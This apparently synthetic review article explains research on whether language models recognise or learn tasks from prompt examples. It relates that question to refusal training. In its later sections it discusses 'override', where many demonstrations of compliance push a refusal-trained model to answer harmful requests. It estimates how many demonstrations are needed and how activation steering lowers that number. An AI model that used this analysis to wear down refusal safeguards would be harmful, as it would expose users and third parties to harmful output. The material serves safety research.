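# Task recognition and task learning in context, and what they imply for refusal training

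## In-context learning, refusal training and the question that joins them

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. When a prompt includes enough examples of an assistant answering the kind of request the model learned to decline, some models answer a request they would otherwise have refused. Why this happens depends on what in-context learning is, which researchers have debated since 2020.

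### Learning from a prompt

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to make the true next tokens more probable. Ordinary text contains many tasks, though nobody identifies them for the model. Examples include reviews with star ratings, phrase books, and exam papers with the answers at the back.

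Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and ends with a fifth review that has no label. A capable pretrained model usually continues with one of those two words, and usually the right one. Each labelled review is called a demonstration, or shot. A prompt with several demonstrations is few-shot, and a prompt with none is zero-shot.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried this on dozens of tasks with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting, which used as many demonstrations as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. The weights stayed the same throughout, whereas fine-tuning, the usual method until then, changes them and typically needs thousands of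 labelled examples for each task.

The quiz result is odder than it looks because the answers to other quiz questions do not contain the answer to this one, so the demonstrations can hardly have supplied the facts needed to answer it.

### How a model comes to refuse

Pretraining gives a model no general rule against answering harmful requests. Developers add refusal afterwards by fine-tuning, usually in stages. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the open OLMo 2 models went through three stages: supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer.

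Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on requests paired with exemplary replies. For a harmful request, the exemplary reply is a refusal. Refusals can be a small part of this data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the recipe of the later Olmo 3 models, lists 2.1 million examples for this stage and 150,000 preference pairs for the next. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. Developers have a reason to mix safety data with other data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, notes that its safety data alone would pair short task requests almost only with refusals. A model trained only on that data might well learn to refuse any short request.

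Preference optimisation works by comparison. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, each training item has a request, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. For each reply, take the log of its probability under the model in training and subtract the log of its probability under a frozen reference copy. Call the result the reply's gain. The loss for the item, which training tries to make small, is

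−log σ(β × [gain of chosen reply − gain of rejected reply])

where σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that governs how far the model may drift from the reference. Because the loss measures both replies against the reference copy, it needs no separate term to hold the model near its starting point, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

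In safety training, the model itself can generate the two replies. *How I Aligned Your Model* samples three answers to each harmful prompt. When the samples include both a refusal and an unsafe completion, the refusal becomes the chosen reply and the unsafe completion the rejected one. The model can therefore produce either reply when the samples are taken. Training makes the refusal more likely relative to the unsafe completion, but the loss doesn't require the unsafe completion to become impossible.

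In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used human preferences as the reward to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Rewards have since come to measure more than whether the model refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for direct or indirect help. A model trained this way often gives a partial, harmless answer where an older one would have refused outright.

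### Some probability, and the parts of a transformer

The prior is the probability a model gives to a task or behaviour before it has read any demonstration, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply using odds, the ratio of one probability to another. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

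Suppose the odds that a prompt of film reviews calls for sentiment labels, and not some other labelling, start at 1 to 9, and that each demonstration is three times as probable if the task is sentiment. After two demonstrations the odds are even. After four they are 9 to 1, a posterior of 0.9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds start at about −2.2 and each demonstration adds about 1.1, so the log-odds climb in a straight line while the probability follows an S-shaped curve. (The numbers are invented, and real demonstrations need not all carry the same weight.)

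Researchers cannot read such odds directly from a model, but they can read the probability it gives to a particular reply. They usually report this as the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower value means a more likely reply. A reply with probability 0.5 has a negative log-likelihood of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has about 4.6.

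Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and after each layer every token position has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each hidden state has 12,288 numbers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head weights the positions so far by how well they match the current one, then brings back a weighted average of their contents. A second part of the layer then transforms each position separately. An activation direction is a fixed direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers can measure how far a hidden state lies along a direction, or add or subtract the direction while the model runs, and they have found one such direction that controls refusal.

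### Recognising a task or learning one

Brown and colleagues did not know whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from scratch when it sees demonstrations or only identifies tasks it met in pretraining. They put these possibilities on a spectrum and expected different tasks to fall at different points. It seemed to them that GPT-3 learned to unscramble words from the demonstrations, but that it could not have learned to translate that way.

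On the first account, task recognition, the demonstrations show the model which task to do, and the model relies on what it learned in pretraining to do it. For example, four labeled film reviews indicate that the task is sentiment classification. The model already associates a glowing review with the word "positive", so it hardly matters which label is paired with which review. On the second account, task learning, the pairing is essential because the model learns from it a rule that maps inputs to outputs. The rule can be one that pretraining never contained, such as "7" for praise and "3" for complaint. The two names come from *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which defines task recognition with a formula and task learning only in words.

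Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued early for task recognition, which they called "task location". They gave GPT-3 French sentences to translate and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On the larger of the two GPT-3 versions they tried, a bare format of two language names and colons, with no examples, scored 33.3, while ten examples in OpenAI's original format scored 27.9. Adding one example to the bare format lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because GPT-3 took the example for part of a continuing story. These results cover only one task, and they are mixed. On the smaller version the ten examples did best, and OpenAI's own score with 64 examples was higher than any of these. Still, their point that ten sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French is hard to dispute.

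Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model must infer what kind of document it is reading to predict a coherent document, and that it infers the task shared by a set of demonstrations by the same updating of odds. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) then found strong evidence for task recognition in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. When they replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones, scores across 12 models mostly fell by no more than five percentage points. They concluded that language models do not learn new tasks at test time if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, though they allowed that adapting to a format and a set of labels is learning in a looser sense.

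Three papers within the same year suggested the opposite. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers from scratch on linear functions and found that the models could fit functions they had never seen, from examples in the prompt, nearly as well as the best statistical method. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a mechanism in which the model's layers apply a standard learning procedure to the demonstrations as they process the prompt, without changing the weights.

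These results contradict each other less than the titles suggest. Min and colleagues tested models trained on a great deal of ordinary text, using tasks common in such text. The other three groups trained networks only on number problems, where there is no known task to rely on. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The accounts are also not perfectly distinct. Pan and colleagues concede that a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be relating it to concepts from pretraining, which would make it an advanced kind of recognition.

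### Removed, or harder to find?

Refusal also maps inputs to outputs: harmful requests to refusals, and other requests to answers. The task recognition and task learning accounts therefore both apply to it, but they raise different concerns.

If demonstrations only locate behaviours that a model already has, then examples of an assistant complying can work only if the model still has that behaviour. If such examples led a model that normally refuses to answer, that would then mean refusal training had made compliance harder to reach without removing it from the weights. Some evidence from outside in-context learning is consistent with this. *ALTSTEER* (2026), reviewing recent work, describes refusal-based safety training as often shallow and brittle.

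If the model learns the task from demonstrations, the same answer is much weaker evidence of what survived refusal training. The model could have learned from the prompt to answer every request, much as it learns to label praise "7". Refusal training might have worked completely, and the prompt might then have taught the model to answer anyway. That would be an awkward failure, because a model that learned better from prompts could also be easier to teach not to refuse.

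Under both accounts, the demonstrations do not supply the knowledge in the answer. Examples on other subjects do not contain the facts needed to answer a new request, just as ten sentence pairs do not contain the French language. But demonstrations can change whether the model uses what it knows. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) raises the question in its broadest form, asking whether existing alignment techniques can adequately address the harm that language models can cause. It treats in-context learning as central to both that harm and the models' capabilities.

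Override occurs when a model answers a request with demonstrations in its prompt that it would refuse without them. Only the demonstrations differ between the two cases, while the model and the request stay the same. Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing is therefore not override, and neither is an answer to a request that the model would have answered anyway. Because models choose their words partly at random, a single pair of replies is weak evidence, so researchers compare rates. If a model refuses a set of requests 95% of the time without demonstrations and 40% of the time with them, and answers the rest, override accounts for the difference of 55 percentage points.

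Measuring refusal also requires deciding what counts as one. A program that searches for stock phrases will count a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked its refusal detector on five sets of harmful requests against WildGuard, a trained classifier that labels replies by their meaning rather than their wording. Safe completions, which offer general safety information but withhold the harmful part, are harder to classify. They are not refusals in the old sense, but they do not answer the request either, so they do not count as override.

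## Experiments that separate task recognition from task learning

An ordinary few-shot prompt cannot show whether a model is recognising a task or learning it, because the labels are familiar and correct and either ability could produce good answers. Experimenters have therefore altered prompts in ways that should impair only one of the two abilities.

### Three versions of one prompt

Pan and colleagues start from a definition. Write the demonstrations as pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K), each an input with its label, and the new input as x_test. A model that relies on task recognition alone satisfies

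p(y | x_test, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x_test, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The prediction on the left side of the equation depends on the input-label pairs, while the one on the right depends on the inputs and labels but not on how they are paired. If the equation holds, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations won't change the prediction. A model that relies on task learning should do much worse after such a shuffle.

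The experiment has three conditions. Applied to two labelled film reviews and a third for the model to label, they look like this:

| Review | GOLD | RANDOM | ABSTRACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish." | The sentiment is positive | The sentiment is negative | 0 |
| "I walked out after an hour." | The sentiment is negative | The sentiment is negative | 1 |
| "The best cast in years." | The sentiment is … | The sentiment is … | … |
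| Correct answer | positive | positive | 0 |

GOLD is the normal prompt, where both task recognition and task learning can help. RANDOM picks each label at random from the usual set, so the pairing of reviews and labels carries no information, though with two labels about half will be right by chance. The correct answer for the last review stays the same. ABSTRACT keeps the pairing consistent but replaces the labels with digits, letters or symbols, and removes template words such as "sentiment" that would reveal the task. Pan and colleagues noticed that even digits have associations, such as "0" with negative, so they randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt, which meant that a model that ignored the pairs would have to guess.

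The experiments used 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxicity, topic, stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. The models were GPT-3 in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, LLaMA from 7 billion to 65 billion, and OPT from 350 million to 66 billion. Each prompt contained 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations.

With eight demonstrations, RANDOM scores beat guessing by about 10 points for the smallest GPT-3 and about 5 for the smallest OPT, and neither larger models nor more demonstrations raised them much. ABSTRACT scores started lower. In small models they stayed about equally low regardless of the number of demonstrations, but the largest models with 32 demonstrations scored well above their RANDOM level, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT matched GOLD with only 16. LLaMA-65B also improved but did not reach its GOLD score. The gap between GOLD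 and RANDOM was negligible for small models with eight demonstrations and widened with scale.

The slopes are more reliable evidence than the levels, because ABSTRACT differs from the other conditions in both its labels and its bare template. The slope was also steeper for sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model size at which task learning seems to appear depends on how hard the task is.

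### Whether correct labels matter

The RANDOM condition comes from Min and colleagues. Their 12 models are six language models, each scored in two ways. Direct scoring picks the label that is most probable given the input, while channel scoring picks the label that makes the input most probable. With 16 demonstrations, random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, losses so small that task learning seemed to play no part.

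Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Under direct scoring, using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the proper set. When either the labels or the inputs were left out, performance was about the same as with no demonstrations. This evidence suggests that demonstrations mostly show a model what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how the two are arranged in the prompt.

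Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, came to a different view. They varied the share of correct labels and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of labels that are correct)

Sensitivity is the slope β₁ of accuracy against the fraction of correct labels. Across 17 datasets it was about 0.31 in the paper's set-up, so going from all-correct to all-wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On one hate speech dataset it was 0.815.

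Random labels in a two-class task are correct about half the time, so a slope of 0.31 predicts a loss of about 15 points, not 31. This explains part of the disagreement, but 15 points is still far more than 2.6.

Scoring explains some of the rest, because channel scoring makes models less sensitive to labels. Yoo and colleagues tried two valid set-ups. They first reproduced the small effect using channel scoring, five datasets and macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. When they switched to direct scoring, plain accuracy and all 17 datasets, the labels had a much larger effect.

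Averaging over datasets also hides large differences between them. Individual sensitivities ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, and where they were under 0.1, the models could hardly do the task. A model that is guessing does no worse with incorrect labels, so these tasks make labels look unimportant. Min and colleagues themselves report a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels for one model on a financial news dataset.

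The hate speech figure may overstate how much the pairing of inputs with labels matters, because the dataset's classes are unbalanced. Inverting the labels also changes which label is most common in the prompt, so a model that simply favours the most common label will score well with correct labels and badly with inverted ones, without matching any input to its label. This is recognition under Pan and colleagues' definition, since shuffling the labels doesn't change their proportions. Yoo and colleagues checked for this effect by balancing the classes in the demonstrations for several unbalanced datasets. Sensitivity fell, but it was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and 0.308 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion. The pairing therefore matters, though less than the hate speech figure suggests.

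Model size also matters. Pan and colleagues point out that most of Min and colleagues' experiments used 16 demonstrations and models of 13 billion weights or fewer. In that range, Pan and colleagues also found only a small gap between GOLD and RANDOM. Yoo and colleagues saw sensitivity rise with model size but level off at about 6 billion weights, so the two teams do not quite agree about what happens above that size. The conclusion that models learn no new tasks at test time was reasonable for smaller models on average, but it describes larger ones poorly. Experiments with consistently flipped labels test those larger models more harshly.

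### Two abilities during pretraining

If recognition and learning are separate abilities, one might improve while the other gets worse. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, looked for this in models with released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during pretraining. They tested 16 checkpoints of each model, plus the final one, under the RANDOM and ABSTRACT conditions, using the same 16 datasets as Pan and colleagues.

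An interval between checkpoints counts as competition if one of the two scores, task recognition or task learning, rises while the other falls, and both change by more than one percentage point. The intensity is the size of the fall divided by the size of the rise, so a model that loses four points of recognition while gaining two of learning has an intensity of 2. Every model examined showed some competition, and some showed it in more than half the intervals. Models with a higher average intensity tended to be worse at in-context learning at the end of pretraining, with a correlation of −0.591.

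The word "competition" overstates this evidence. Two scores that varied independently would move in opposite directions about half the time, so frequent opposite movement need not mean that one ability suppresses the other. The correlation is based on at most eleven models and is near the limit of what chance could produce. Model size may also explain the correlation. In the Pythia family, whose six models differ in size but not in training data, average intensity fell sharply as size increased, and larger models tend to be better at in-context learning anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough neurons to use separate ones for each ability, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

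Their practical result is easier to accept. They combined the predictions of the checkpoint that was best at recognition and the one that was best at learning, weighting each by how well it performed, and a pair of small models beat a single model more than twice their combined size. The two best checkpoints are usually different, and whatever the cause, that would be odd if the recognition and learning scores measured the same ability.

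### Rules that pretraining cannot have contained

A weakness of the ABSTRACT condition is that the reviews are still readable English, even though the labels are new, so a model can recognise from the inputs alone that this is probably a sentiment task. It then needs the pairs only to learn which symbol means praise. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and disguises the inputs instead.

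One experiment uses a substitution cipher to replace a share of the words (strictly, tokens) in every input. In the reversible version the replacement is fixed, so "love" might become "today" wherever it appears. In the irreversible version each appearance of "love" gets a new random replacement, so there is no fixed rule to learn. Both versions disguise the same words and leave the rest readable. A model that only recognises the task from the readable words should do equally well on both, so the difference in performance measures learning. The researchers swap words only with others of similar frequency. They also pick demonstrations that contain the disguised words of the test input, so that the model has examples to learn from.

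With 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 64.7% of Amazon reviews correctly under the irreversible cipher and 72.3% under the reversible one, a gain of 7.6 points. The largest gain was 9.5 points, for Qwen 2.5 on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best ending for a passage. Of 16 combinations of model and dataset, 13 showed a gain, one showed no change and two showed a loss of half a point or less. Llama's gain on Amazon reviews grew from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 10.1 with fifty, but its gain on HellaSwag stayed small.

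The model could learn the task without deciphering the text, by noticing that "today" keeps turning up in reviews marked positive and never connecting it with "love". This would still be task learning, since it depends on which label went with which input, but it is much simpler than deciphering. Fang and colleagues have some evidence that the model does decipher. They read off which words the middle and later layers of Llama predicted at the positions where words had been replaced. As the demonstrations went on, the substitute came to rank above the original word. There was no such trend under the irreversible cipher. They call the interpretability results promising but weak.

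One result does not fit Pan and colleagues' account. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights did better than the 8-billion version under both ciphers, but the gap between the ciphers was no larger. Perhaps the larger model's gain in the ABSTRACT condition came partly from better recognition of the task from its readable inputs. Or twenty demonstrations may reveal too little of the cipher for a larger model to exploit. Comparing two sizes cannot show which explanation is right. Instruction tuning also improved the 8-billion model's performance under both ciphers and left the gap similar.

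Another way to rule out recall is to confirm that a model fails without the context. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks built on 500 long contexts. Domain experts invented material, such as a fictional country's legal system, altered real material, or chose obscure and very recent material. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With the contexts, ten models from 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

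The CL-bench scores also understate how much the models learned. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its yes-or-no criteria, which average 16.6 per task, and between a third and almost half of each model's failed answers had formatting errors. The more serious problem here is that most CL-bench contexts state their rules outright, as a manual does, so they test learning from a prompt but not learning a mapping from examples. Only one of the four categories comes close to testing the latter, by having models infer laws from data or work out how a simulated environment behaves. The average score in that category was about 12%, and the best model, GPT-5.1, scored 18.1%.

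### Weights or context

Experiments with ciphers and invented legal systems are designed to keep the task out of the weights. In ordinary training, a model can store information about a task in its weights or learn to get it from the context. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) studies what makes one more likely than the other.

They begin with a measure. Let τ be the task and W the trained weights. The information about the task in the weights is

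I(W; τ) = H(τ) − H(τ | W)

where H(τ) is the uncertainty about which task it is and H(τ | W) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the weights. Now let I_k(ρ) be the least information the weights can hold if the model, given a context of length k, is to keep its average error at or below ρ. For any longer context m that contains the shorter one,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

A model with a longer context can ignore the extra text and do whatever a model with a shorter context does, so it never needs to store more in its weights and may need to store less. This proves only what is possible, since training might still store everything in the weights.

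One team fine-tuned Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on exam questions with eight documents attached to each. Depending on the run, none, four or all eight of the documents came from the question's own field. Training with more documents from the question's field improved test scores when the test documents supported the right answer. It also lowered scores when there were no documents, and made the models easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong answer. In a separate pretraining experiment with a fixed amount of text, scores on general language tests peaked with a context window of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer windows. The largest of those models had 750 million weights, so it is unknown whether much bigger models would peak at the same length.

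A smaller experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues comes closest to Pan and colleagues' question. Uzunoglu's team trained tiny models, with up to 7.5 million weights, on four artificial tasks and varied the number of demonstrations in each training prompt. On two of the tasks, simple operations on bits and on strings, models trained with more demonstrations came to depend on them, and did increasingly worse when the demonstrations at test time followed a wrong rule. This dependence did not grow on arithmetic modulo 10. On a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, it grew only at the longest context. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model relies on the context when that is the easier way to reduce its training error. Consistent with this, a rough measure of training difficulty fell only on the bit and string tasks.

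The task alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model recognises it or learns it in context. The same rule can be stored in one model's weights but not in another's, depending on what the prompts looked like in training.

### A difference of kind or of degree

Pan and colleagues' concession that task learning may be an advanced form of recognition is a stronger objection than it may sound, because it covers even cases that look like pure learning. On the Bayesian view, a model's prediction is

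p(y | x_test, D) = Σ_τ p(y | x_test, τ) × p(τ | D)

where D stands for the demonstrations. The model averages over all the tasks it considers possible, weighting each by its posterior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that the range of tasks in pretraining fixes what a model can infer from a few examples. Take the small transformers that fit linear functions they had never seen. Their training made every linear function possible in advance, so one could describe them as recognising the right function among infinitely many.

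Stated that broadly, the objection cannot be falsified, because any learner has some range of hypotheses and picking one of them can always be called recognition. The objection also applies to CL-bench, since Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge in their tasks is new but the model already has the reasoning. Fang and colleagues likewise doubt that learning can be completely separated from retrieval, because a model has to understand language before it can learn anything from a prompt. A claim of recognition can be falsified only if "recognition" means selecting from tasks that the weights already store individually.

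With that narrower meaning, we can compare prompts by how much information the demonstrations must supply. A two-class ABSTRACT prompt has two ways to assign the symbols, so a model that already recognises the sentiment task needs one more bit from the demonstrations. With six classes there are 720 assignments, so it needs about 9.5 bits. For a cipher that rearranges thirty words among themselves, it needs about 108. So far, these prompts differ only in degree. A model can also recover part of a task. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) studies which components of a task's underlying concept models recover from demonstrations, instead of whether they recover the task.

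Task recognition and task learning differ in kind only if more of one ability never turns into the other. Three differences would qualify. First, a model that only selects among tasks stored in its weights should fail on a task it hasn't stored, however many demonstrations it gets, while a model that learns should keep improving. Second, selecting should need fewer demonstrations than learning, but require every task to be stored in the weights. Third, the two should use different mechanisms, so that a researcher could damage one without damaging the other.

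In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found all three in a small transformer. They trained it on sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before, according to a table of probabilities. Each table is in effect a task, and they varied the number of tables used in training. With few tables, the network stored them all and used the sequence to identify which one had generated it. It needed only a short sequence to predict well, but it failed on sequences from tables outside the training set. With many tables, it instead estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself, which worked just as well for new tables. With an intermediate number, some networks first learned to estimate and later reverted to storing. The researchers traced the strategies to different circuits by cutting connections one at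 a time.

Gibson and colleagues show that, in some architectures, the type of circuit that selects among stored tables can also handle new ones. So a researcher who found that circuit in another model could not conclude from its design alone that the model was only recognising tasks.

Large language models pass parts of these tests. RANDOM scores are nearly as high with eight demonstrations as with 32, while ABSTRACT scores keep rising, which fits the expectation that selecting a task is quick and learning one is slow. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) also suggests that the two have separate mechanisms, since removing one set of attention heads makes recognition collapse and removing another mainly lowers accuracy. It is harder to test models on tasks not already stored in their weights, because nobody has a list of what a large model's weights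 contain. Ciphers are the best attempt so far, and the gains on them are real but modest. Most likely, large models have two different kinds of process, and nearly every natural prompt uses both in varying proportions.

A model that can produce both a refusal and an answer needs only about one bit of information from the demonstrations, namely which of the two is wanted. Override by itself would therefore not show that the model had learned anything as elaborate as a cipher. Pan and colleagues' method cannot separate the two accounts of override when every demonstration shows the assistant complying, because there is then in effect only one label, and shuffling identical labels changes nothing. It could separate them only with demonstrations in which the assistant answers some requests and refuses others.

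## Demonstrations as evidence for a task the model already knows

According to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, demonstrations are evidence about which behaviour a prompt calls for. The account is precise enough to predict how many demonstrations it takes to change a model's behaviour.

### A posterior over concepts

Xie and colleagues treat each pretraining document as coming from a latent concept, a hidden pattern that governs how the text continues. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Inferring the pattern helps a model predict the rest of the document.

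Now suppose a prompt lists famous people with their nationalities and ends with one more name. The model's prediction is the Bayesian average from the previous section, with an integral in place of the sum because concepts may vary continuously:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The second factor is the posterior. If it concentrates on one concept as demonstrations accumulate, the model has in effect selected that concept without needing a separate selection step.

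The posterior concentrates on the concept that generated the demonstrations because small differences in probability multiply across demonstrations. After n demonstrations, the probability of the prompt under a wrong concept, divided by its probability under the right one, is exp(n × r), where r is the average log ratio per demonstration. If r settles below zero, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. For example, if each demonstration is half as probable under the wrong concept, ten of them cut its relative weight by a factor of 1,024.

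Prompts are unusual documents, however, because they jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, which a real biography does not do. Such jumps are improbable under every concept, and they may happen to be less improbable under a wrong one. Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the model still makes the best possible prediction if each demonstration provides more evidence about the concept than the jumps can obscure. They measure this evidence by adding up, token by token, how far the predictions of the right concept diverge from those of the wrong one. Longer demonstrations therefore help. The inputs also provide evidence, not only the labels, which fits the finding of Min and colleagues that random labels often do little harm.

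The proof assumes that the model has matched the pretraining distribution exactly and that this distribution included the right concept. To see what real networks do, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC. It has five concepts and 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens in total. Each concept is a table of probabilities for moving between hidden states that emit tokens. They trained small networks on the dataset and gave them prompts with 0 to 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations.

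Accuracy also rose with model size. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 demonstrations of the longest length tested, transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers reached 60%, 81% and 85%. The 12-layer and 16-layer models had the same loss on held-out pretraining text, so the larger model's gain did not come from predicting ordinary documents better. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, reached 96%, so this kind of in-context learning evidently does not require a transformer.

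In-context learning failed in three variants of the experiment. When all the pretraining documents came from a single concept, extra demonstrations made no difference, presumably because there was nothing to infer. When the documents contained every possible transition between tokens but no consistent concepts, the model did not learn to use demonstrations either. When the prompts came from five new concepts, a model trained on the original five could not learn them from any number of demonstrations tried.

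The last failure is a pure case of task recognition, but the dataset may have made it inevitable. GINC has only five concepts, and Gibson and colleagues' small transformer also stored its tasks when there were few of them. GINC therefore shows that selecting among stored concepts is enough to produce in-context learning, but it doesn't show that large language models do nothing else. Because GINC's true prior is known, it also allows a check that real text does not. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, retrained small models on such data and recovered roughly equal priors for the five concepts, which matches the true prior.

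### From Bayes' rule to a curve

To apply this to a large model, one needs a formula with few enough unknowns to fit. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, get one by reducing the space of concepts to two: a target concept c, such as a particular persona, and its complement c′, which covers everything else. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule in log-odds form is

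log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which they call b. The second term is the evidence.

Suppose every demonstration fits the target concept. Each one then costs c nothing and makes c′ less probable by a constant factor, so N demonstrations should add N equal amounts to the log-odds. In practice, later demonstrations shift models less than early ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the contribution of the n-th demonstration shrink as A × n^(−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the first N contributions gives approximately

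A / (1 − α) × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

where γ is the evidence strength. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the total is the square root of N. The first demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds, the second adds 0.41 and the hundredth adds only 0.05.

This step is a heuristic, so the resulting formula has to be judged by how well it fits. Earlier work on long prompts had found that the negative log-likelihood of the next reply falls as a power of the number of demonstrations, N, and Bigelow and colleagues use the same form for the evidence. But their formula does not reproduce that power law, because once the log-odds are well above zero, it makes the negative log-likelihood fall faster than any power of N. The discount also departs from strict Bayesian updating, in which independent demonstrations of equal quality count equally.

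The last ingredient is activation steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the model's hidden states while it runs. Suppose the log-odds of the concept can be read off a hidden state v as a weighted sum of its numbers, plus a constant. Adding m copies of a direction d to v then changes the log-odds by m times a fixed amount, a, whatever the prompt contains. Steering thus has the same effect as changing the prior. Putting the parts together,

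log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of the target behaviour is σ(log-odds), where σ is the S-shaped function that also appears in the DPO loss. Against N^(1−α), the log-odds form a straight line and the probability forms an S-shaped curve. Steering slides the curve left or right without changing its shape.

### The crossing point

The target behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the crossing point:

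N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already positive, the behaviour is dominant before any demonstration and there is nothing to cross.

If there is no steering, and γ = 1 and α = 0.5, then N* is the square of b. (These values are invented for illustration.) Prior odds of 1:20 have a natural logarithm of about −3.0, so the behaviour takes over at about 9 demonstrations. Prior odds of 1:3,000 have a logarithm of about −8.0, so it takes over at about 64. Halving γ raises the second figure to 16 squared, or about 256.

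| Prior odds | N* with γ = 1 | N* with γ = 0.5 | N* with γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 9 | 36 | 144 |
| 1:3,000 | 64 | 256 | 1,026 |
| 1:1,000,000,000 | 429 | 1,718 | 6,871 |

Lowering the prior gives surprisingly little protection. Going from 1:20 to 1:3,000 makes the behaviour 150 times less likely at the start but multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by only about seven, because the formula uses the logarithm of the odds. At odds of one to a billion, 429 demonstrations are still enough. Steering can also undo much of the protection. If a·m is 3, the crossing for odds of 1:3,000 drops from 64 demonstrations to 25.

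According to the formula, enough demonstrations will eventually produce a behaviour if the evidence strength γ is positive and the prior is above zero. Lowering the prior increases the number needed, and only reducing γ to zero stops demonstrations from having any effect. A lower prior can still help if the number needed is more than fits in a context window. But if refusal training changes b and leaves γ alone, a model that refuses reliably in ordinary use will answer once the prompt contains enough examples of compliance.

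The curve also makes short tests misleading. With odds of 1:3,000 and the same γ and α, the probability of the behaviour is about 2% after 16 demonstrations, 12% after 36, 50% after 64 and 88% after 100. A test that stopped at 16 would rarely show the behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues describe this kind of sudden change as a safety concern and argue that predicting where it happens could help control models.

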